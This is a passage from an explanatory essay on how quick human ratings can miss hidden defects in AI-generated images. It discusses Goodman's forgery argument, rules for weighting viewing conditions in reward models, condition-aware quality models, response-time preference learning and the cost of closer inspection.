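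Seeing many flawed pictures doesn't have to make people less sensitive to flaws. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 American intelligence analysts a half-hour lesson that pointed out patterns in 50 generated images and seven real ones. The analysts' accuracy rose nine percentage points from 72%, mostly because they mistook fewer real photographs for generated ones. The team didn't retest them, so nobody knows how long the gain lasted.

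These experiments suggest that people learn to see flaws when someone points them out, but learn little otherwise. Raters who only glance may therefore never acquire the skill, which is a different concern from losing it.

### Goodman's forgery

The philosopher Nelson Goodman connects knowing about a flaw with learning to see it. In *Languages of Art* (1968), he imagines someone who looks at an original painting and a forgery and knows which is which, but can't see any difference. Goodman argues that there is still an aesthetic difference between the two paintings for this viewer now.

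He gives three reasons, which Allesøe's *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* (2018) quotes in full. The knowledge is evidence that there may be a difference the viewer can learn to see. It gives the present look "a role as training" for seeing it. It also changes the present experience because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains, the viewer starts to search the paintings for differences that nobody would otherwise look for.

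Goodman's historical example is Han van Meegeren, whose forgeries passed as newly discovered Vermeers in the 1930s. Leading experts accepted paintings that any well-informed amateur can now tell from a Vermeer. According to Goodman, the experts had to judge the first forgery on its own. Once they had accepted it, they used it as an example of Vermeer's work when judging the next, so each mistake made another more likely. After the fraud came to light, people could group the forgeries together and compare them with the real Vermeers.

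The experts' problem came from wrong labels rather than worn-out eyes, and correct labels solved it. Developers risk a similar mistake when they use pictures that passed a quick look as good examples for training a generator or teaching new raters.

Philosophers have raised several objections to Goodman's argument. Allesøe, following an earlier critic, asks why the difference should count as aesthetic. Knowing who painted a picture helps an archivist classify it but doesn't show whether the picture is good. Allesøe adds that experts are sometimes wrong about which work is the fake.

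*Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* raises the problem of why we should learn anything about a forgery from a change in how we look at it. A comedian can get an audience to hear silly English sentences in an Italian aria, but this teaches the audience nothing about the aria. Goodman answers that the new way of looking is a step towards being able to tell the forgery from the original.

Perfect doubles, which nobody could ever tell apart, are a problem for that answer. Goodman replies that looking alone can't establish that two pictures are perfect doubles, since someone may later notice a difference. *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination* argues that the problem remains. If a difference matters only because somebody could learn to see it, then one that nobody could ever see doesn't matter. The paper suggests relying instead on what the works really are, such as whether one of them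 is original.

The objection about perfect doubles doesn't apply to hidden defects, because people do notice these in a closer viewing condition. A merged hand also clearly affects how a picture looks to anyone who has noticed it. Goodman's argument is harder to apply to ordinary viewers. His viewer knows there is something to find, while someone scrolling through a feed doesn't know and isn't training for anything. The argument therefore gives little reason to think that a defect matters to people who never learn of it.

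It applies better to raters, because developers rely on their looking and could tell them what they missed. If nobody tells them, the raters have no evidence that there is more to see and no reason to look differently next time. Geissler and colleagues' results suggest that Goodman was too optimistic about the effect of simply knowing that a picture is fake, since being told this about a single picture didn't help people recognize the next one. People did learn in the 2019 experiment, where they saw two pictures side by side and got the answer after each guess, a setup closer to Goodman's example.

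### Who would notice a decline?

Raters in phone apps judge at most a few pairs in a session, so the task itself gives them little chance to adapt. Contractors who rank pictures for months have more chance to. A developer who collects only quick judgments would struggle to tell if either group had become worse at detecting flaws.

In the example at the start of this section, people who glance at 100 pictures notice flaws in 19 of them before training and, if hidden defects have doubled, in about three afterwards. The developer would record an 85% fall in flawed pictures, although the real fall, from 30 to 21, is 30%. The records would look much the same if the raters had become careless or got used to the flaws.

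The rarity of flaws could make this worse, because psychologists have often found that people miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. As training removes obvious defects, raters may therefore start to overlook some of the few that remain. Feedback might not prevent this. *You shall not pass*, which describes experiments where people checked faces to detect fake identity documents that seldom appeared, concludes that feedback helps people match faces in some circumstances but not all. It also cites an argument that people may miss more of what is rare only when they get feedback.

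The usual checks on raters wouldn't reveal the problem either. Agreement stays high if everyone misses the same defects, and easy test questions only identify inattentive raters. Raters' confidence is a poor guide too. In Geissler and colleagues' experiment, its correlation with accuracy on generated images was only 0.12.

A developer can separate changes in the raters from changes in the pictures by keeping a fixed set of old pictures with every known flaw marked. If raters find fewer flaws in that set than they did a year ago, the raters have changed. To find out whether the pictures have changed, someone who knows what to look for has to closely inspect a sample from each new version of the generator.

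Guo and colleagues found abnormal skin patterns in more than half of the portraits they examined from StyleGAN3, a generator published in 2021. These patterns often included small oval or diamond shapes that are hard to see at normal size but clear under magnification. According to the team, nobody had reported the shapes before, although researchers had used the generator for years.

Inspecting a sample closely needn't take much work. With 400 pictures from each version, a developer could estimate the share of flawed ones to within about four or five percentage points, which is enough to tell 21% from 30%. At five minutes per picture, this would take about 33 hours per version.

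## How can one reward model take several viewing conditions into account?

One person can closely inspect 400 pictures in less than a working week, but someone still has to decide how much the defects they find should count. Most people will only glance at a generator's pictures, and a few will open them on a large screen, so giving each picture a single score requires weighing these views against each other.

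The choice affects which of the two pictures from the earlier example ranks higher. Picture A, with its merged hand, has a value of 0.7 in a phone feed, −0.5 on a full screen and −2.0 under zoom, while the plain picture B has a value of 0.6 in all three conditions. Suppose that 95% of views happen in the feed and 5% on a full screen.

| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
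| Weighted average over conditions | 0.64 | 0.6 | A |
| Worst condition | −0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Average of the worst tenth of views | 0.1 | 0.6 | B |
| Value in the feed, if defects found under zoom have a severity of at most 1 | Rejected | 0.6 | B |

### Averaging over views

The weighted average is

score(x) = Σ w(c) · R(x, c),

where w(c) is the share of views that happen in condition c, and R(x, c) is picture x's value there. If a share s of views is full-screen, A scores 0.7 − 1.2s, which gives the earlier threshold: B overtakes A once more than one view in twelve is full-screen. The rule assumes that many small gains can make up for one large loss. Each feed viewer gains 0.1 from seeing A instead of B, and each full-screen viewer loses 1.1, so eleven feed viewers balance one full-screen viewer.

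The main weakness is that developers rarely know the weights. An app can log how often people open a picture full-screen, but not how often they print a downloaded copy. A developer who knows only that the share is between 3% and 15% can't use the rule to tell which picture is better. The weights may also differ between pictures, since people presumably enlarge striking pictures more often than plain ones.

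Developers may not have to fix the weights before training. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) tunes a separate generator for each reward and combines them when making a picture. As described earlier, training on a score r₁ with strength k multiplies each picture's probability by e^(k · r₁). If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities from two generators tuned this way, then

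p₁^w₁ · p₂^w₂ ∝ p_old · e^(k · (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂)),

provided that the weights add up to 1. This is what training on the weighted average would have produced. The paper combines different kinds of preference, but the same mathematics would let a developer tune one generator for feeds and another for full screens, then change the mix when the viewing logs change.

### Protecting the worst views

A more cautious rule scores each picture by its worst condition:

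score(x) = min over c of R(x, c).

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies a similar rule to groups of people with different tastes. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges an outcome by how well the worst-off person does. But *MaxMin-RLHF* averages each group's scores over all outputs before taking the minimum across groups. This is less strict than taking the minimum for each picture, because a group's average can be good despite a few terrible outputs.

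The worst-condition rule needs no weights, but it counts a condition that accounts for one view in a million as much as one that accounts for half of all views. Adding zoom to the list lowers A's score from −0.5 to −2.0 even if nobody zooms. Since every picture has visible defects at some magnification, the rule can easily turn into a scrutiny target with no limit on how closely the picture is inspected.

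A compromise is to average the worst share of views, a quantity that financial analysts call conditional value at risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses it for rewards. For a share α, a form of the definition that also works when many views have the same value is

score(x) = max over η of [η − E(max(η − R, 0)) / α],

where E is the average over all views, R is the value of a view and η is a threshold. For A, the best threshold is 0.7. The full-screen views fall short of it by 1.2, which averages 0.06 over all views. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.6, so the score is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The same result follows from averaging the worst tenth directly, since half of it consists of full-screen views at −0.5 and half of feed views at 0.7.

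The share α is as arbitrary as the weights, and A wins only if it is above 60%. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, mix the worst share with the ordinary average:

(1 − λ) · average + λ · average of the worst share.

With the worst tenth, A scores 0.64 − 0.54λ, so even a small weight on the worst views (λ above about 0.07) makes B win. Liang and Yu tested their method on Stable Diffusion without retraining it, by favouring the more promising candidates at each step of generation. The method improved the worst results while keeping the average competitive. However, their worst share consists of the generator's worst pictures rather than the worst views of one picture.

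It also matters whether a "view" means a condition or a person. The feed value of 0.7 averages people who miss the hand and value A at 1.0 with people who notice it and value A at −2.0. With 5% of views on a full screen, 12% of all viewers notice the hand, so the worst tenth of individual views is worth −2.0, not 0.1. Individual views are the right unit if the aim is to protect people from bad experiences, but they make the rule much more cautious.

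Both cautious rules also need values that are comparable between conditions, which ordinary votes don't provide. Full-screen votes show how far A is behind B on a full screen, but not whether A is worth less there than in a feed, because adding 5 to every full-screen score would predict the same votes. The weighted average doesn't have this problem, because such constants cancel out in the difference between two pictures' averages.

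In *The effect of viewing distance and display peak luminance*, Hammou, Krasula and colleagues put two viewing distances on one scale by having people compare videos across them. Thirty volunteers watched two versions of a video on two televisions, sometimes with one twice as far away as the other, and chose the version closer to the original. The team gave up on similar comparisons across brightness after people in a pilot test strongly favoured the brighter screen. People who compare pictures on a phone and a monitor might likewise choose based on the screen.

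A simpler solution is to measure how far each picture falls short of the best one in the same condition. A falls short by 0 in the feed and 1.1 on a full screen, while B falls short by 0.1 and 0. B still wins because its largest shortfall is smaller, and this requires no comparison across screens.

### A ceiling on defects

Developers can also keep casual appeal as the goal and limit the defects that close inspection finds:

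maximise R(x, feed), subject to D(x, zoom) ≤ d,

where D is the total severity of the defects and d is the ceiling. This assumes that defects below the ceiling don't matter and that no amount of appeal can excuse those above it. A's merged hand has a severity of 3, so A loses under any ceiling below 3 and wins under any other. The ceiling decides everything, and nothing in the two pictures indicates where it should be.

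The developer also has to choose between limiting the severity of each picture and limiting the average severity. *Constrained Diffusion Models with Primal-Dual Inference* (2026) draws this distinction for generators in general. If the average may be as high as 0.3, a generator can still make a picture like A one time in ten. A limit on each picture better protects the person who prints that picture.

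The closest test of such a ceiling in training comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people vote between pictures without knowing which generator made them. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about five million of these votes. Votes alone were a poor guide, since the generator FLUX.2-dev, when trained only on the vote-based score, won just 50.7% of comparisons with the original model, as judged by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

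The team then rewarded pictures for following the prompt as well, which worked much better. In 205 failures of the generator trained this way, they found two recurring faults: garbled text that nobody had asked for, and a photographic look where the prompt asked for an illustration. They had a vision-language model check for these faults during training and cancel the reward for appeal when it found one:

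new score = z − v · max(z, 0).

Here z is the picture's preference score relative to the average, and v is 1 if the check finds a fault and 0 if it doesn't. Avoiding a fault earns nothing extra, so the generator can't raise its score just by satisfying the checks. The trained generator won 63.5% of comparisons with the untrained one when the team used this veto, and 52.6% when they instead added the check results to the score as a separate reward. The gap was even larger when they replaced their own reward model with PickScore, a public one.

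This makes a veto worth trying for artefacts, where Hong and colleagues' added reward improved realism at the expense of aesthetics. But the veto didn't improve the overall result for Ban and colleagues, whose generator won 64.2% of comparisons without any checks for the two faults. The best result, 66.0%, came from averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the veto. The team ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The checks used pictures 512 pixels wide, but the finished generator makes them at 1,024, so the checks couldn't have caught a defect that only appears at the larger size.

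A developer could make the ceiling less arbitrary by setting it according to the prompt, with a low ceiling for a poster or a diagram and a higher one for a joke to send to a friend. Ban and colleagues similarly switched off each check for prompts where the supposed fault was what the user wanted, and this raised the win rate from 55.9% to 63.5%.

### Giving the model the viewing condition

All four rules need scores for more than one condition. Training a separate reward model for each condition would leave very few votes for the rarer ones. A single model can take the condition c as an extra input and output a score r(x, c). Developers train it with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, using the difference r(x, c) − r(y, c), where c is the condition the rater was in. They can then compute scores for several conditions and combine them by any rule. Netflix's VMAF v1 already adjusts for one part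 of the condition, the viewing distance.

*Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment*, by Safonov and Vatolin, is the most developed example. They compressed 25 source videos with five encoders to make 650 versions, then collected over 250,000 comparisons from nearly 10,000 people on more than 300 Android devices. People watched two versions of a video one after the other in full screen, and could replay them before choosing one or calling them equal. Two of every 12 comparisons had an obvious answer, to catch careless participants. Most people used their own brightness setting, but the app set some screens to their minimum or maximum.

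In the first stage, Safonov and Vatolin estimate a quality score q for each video with the Blade-Chest model:

P(i beats j in condition z) = σ(‖f_c(q_i, z) − f_b(q_j, z)‖² − ‖f_c(q_j, z) − f_b(q_i, z)‖²),

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^−u). The condition z consists of the screen's size, resolution, brightness and type, and the light around it. Two small neural networks, f_c and f_b, turn a video's score and the condition into two points, the "chest" and the "blade". As in a sword fight, a video probably wins if its blade is closer to the other's chest than the other's blade is to its own. Training alternates between improving the scores and improving the networks.

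The first-stage model predicts the chance that people would prefer one video to another, but a streaming company usually needs a score for a single video. In the second stage, another small network takes the viewing condition and the output of an existing quality measure, such as VMAF, and outputs an adjusted score. To train this network, Safonov and Vatolin draw random but physically plausible conditions and use the first-stage model to predict which video people would prefer in each. The training can then include combinations that no participant experienced, such as a large, dim phone in bright sunlight.

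To test the method on unfamiliar devices, they trained it without the votes from one phone model and checked its predictions for that phone. They did this for three phones. The table shows Kendall correlations with people's votes before and after the adjustment. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that a measure gets 75% of pairs right, and 0.6 means 80%.

| Quality measure | Xiaomi Redmi Note 13 | Samsung Galaxy A55 | Xiaomi Redmi Note 8 Pro |
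| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VMAF | 0.51 to 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.57 |
| AVQT | 0.44 to 0.69 | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| LPIPS | 0.31 to 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 0.31 to 0.63 |
| PSNR | 0.47 to 0.48 | 0.45 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.43 |

Across 32 measures and three phones, the correlation rose in 83 of 96 cases. Most of the declines were small and affected measures that had gained little on the other phones.

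The size of some gains is puzzling because both videos in a comparison were on the same phone, and an adjustment that preserves the order of the original scores can't change which video scores higher. Either the network learned to reverse some of the measures' rankings, or part of the gain comes from how the test handled ties. The test description also mentions new phones but not new videos, so the results might be weaker on unfamiliar videos.

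### What would have to change for generated media

Safonov and Vatolin's participants compared versions of the same video that differed only in compression damage. Generated pictures can differ in appeal as well as in defects, so the model would need at least two numbers for each picture, one for its appeal and one for its hidden defects. In the Blade-Chest formula as Safonov and Vatolin use it, two items with the same score q tie in every viewing condition. But pictures A and B tie when the visibility of the merged hand is 0.13 and are far from tied under zoom.

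The description of the viewing condition would also have to include time, attention and the freedom to zoom. These are harder to simulate than a smaller screen, because blur fades fairly smoothly as a picture shrinks, but a viewer either looks at the hand or doesn't. So real votes would have to cover both quick looks and close inspection.

Adjusting an existing reward model's output for the viewing condition would achieve little if the model's input is too small to show the defect. The model has to take both the viewing condition and the full-size picture as input.

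For some defects, a picture from the untrained generator can replace the missing original. To detect the unwanted photographic look, Ban and colleagues compared each new picture with one the untrained generator had made from the same prompt. The same comparison could reveal colours that become more saturated during training. It is less useful for detecting a merged hand, because the two generators draw different hands and both may get them wrong.

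### Judging the same pair twice

A developer could replace many of the invented numbers in this example with measured ones, starting by logging the size at which outputs are displayed, how long they stay on screen, and how often people zoom in or download them. Safonov and Vatolin's app shows that some of this logging is possible without collecting names or locations.

The developer would then show people pairs of pictures for a few seconds, ask which they prefer, and ask again after they have inspected the same pair on a large screen. Because the same person answers twice, differences in taste between raters don't affect the result. *A Subjective Dataset for Multi-Screen Video Streaming Applications* (Barman, Reznik and Martini, 2023) used a similar approach for compressed video, with 26 people rating the same clips on a phone, a tablet and a television. People nearly always rated a clip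 highest on the phone, where even the worst clips averaged at least "fair".

The quick look has to come first, because people can't forget a merged hand once they have seen it. But they may then stick to their first answer to seem consistent, or change it for no particular reason. Adding one group that inspects the pairs from the start and another that gets two quick looks would help to separate these effects.

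The study should report how many people switch each way and for how many pairs the majority changes, because the total number of changed answers can be misleading by itself. In the example, 52% of people choose A in the feed and 7% choose it under zoom. If each answer were independent, 52% of people would change their answer between the feed and zoom, but 50% would also change it between two quick looks at the feed, because A and B are almost tied there. The direction of the changes is much more informative. Between the feed and zoom, 49% would switch from A to B and only 3% from B to A, whereas the switches between two quick looks would balance.

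Finally, the developer should run the matched training described earlier, with one copy of the generator trained on quick answers and another on careful ones. Training a further copy for each combination rule would show how the rules work in practice. All copies should get the same number of labels, and the developer should compare them at several strengths of training, since the damage may only appear late. New raters would then judge the pictures under the viewing conditions recorded in the logs. If pictures from the copy trained on careful answers look just as good in a feed, the developer can remove hidden defects without losing casual appeal, and the choice of weights matters much less.

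### Does a slow answer mean a weak preference?

Casual votes give too little weight to rare, serious defects because they don't show how strongly people prefer a picture. Response time might provide that information with almost no extra effort.

The idea comes from the drift-diffusion model in psychology, in which evidence for one option builds up with random noise until it reaches a limit and the person decides. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, apply it to reward models. If Δ is the difference in value between x and y, and a is how much evidence the person waits for, then

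P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2aΔ))

average time = a · tanh(aΔ) / Δ.

With a = 1/2, the upper formula is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a difference in value grows from 3 to 6, the share of people who choose x rises only from 95% to 99.8%, which is hard to detect, but the average decision takes 45% less time.

Response times could also help when only some raters notice a defect. At a visibility of 0.16, A's average value is 0.08 below B's, but A still wins 51% of the votes. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that combining votes with response times can recover the true average from such a mixture of raters, even if each rater answers only once. They assume that everyone waits for the same amount of evidence. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that a model can adapt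 to unfamiliar raters using votes and response times but not, in general, using votes alone.

The evidence from real people is more limited. Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on Pick-a-Pic images, but they simulated both the votes and the response times. Echenique and colleagues used real choices between a smaller payment now and a larger one later. Adding response times brought the estimate closer to people's average preference, but the estimate from choices alone was already very close.

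*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within one rater's answers, because some people are slower than others. In simulations, the method needed 61 to 83% as much data as the standard one, but response times didn't help with real judgments of chatbot answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the raters' other tasks, such as explaining their choices, obscured the effect. Agreement between raters was a better sign of how strong a preference was, and using it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by three percentage points.

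Response time can also mislead when a defect is hidden. A rater who searches for 20 seconds, finds the merged hand and immediately picks B has a strong preference, but the formula treats the slow answer as a near tie. People also wait for more evidence when told to inspect a picture than when told to glance at it, so times from the two conditions aren't comparable. Response time is still worth recording, but for now a developer shouldn't use it to measure how much a defect bothers people.

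### The cost of looking longer

Suppose a developer collects a million quick judgments at about four seconds each, which takes 1,111 hours. If raters also inspect some of the pairs closely, the increase in rating time is

share inspected × (time per inspection / time per quick judgment).

With one minute per inspection, the ratio of the times is 15.

| Pairs inspected | Extra hours | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- |
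| 2,000 | 33 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 167 | 15% |
| 50,000 | 833 | 75% |
| 1,000,000 | 16,667 | 1,500% |

Inspecting every pair is expensive. But a reward model that takes the viewing condition as an input can learn appeal mostly from quick votes, and use the pairs that were inspected to learn how inspection changes the ranking.

A minute may also be more than raters need. In Hammou and colleagues' study of viewing distance, 25 people made 25,762 comparisons over four one-hour sessions each, or about one every 14 seconds, including breaks. At that speed, inspecting 50,000 pairs would add only 17.5%. But the participants could look at the original video, and compression damage tends to affect much of the picture, so a slack guitar string would probably take longer to find.

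Checking whether there is a problem takes much less work than training on the answers. In an example like this one, a developer can use 2,000 pairs to estimate the difference between the shares of people who switch each way to within two or three percentage points. The raters would need about 73 hours, including the group that inspects from the start and the group that gets two quick looks. The pairs should come from the generator both before and after training, because training can make a rare defect common.
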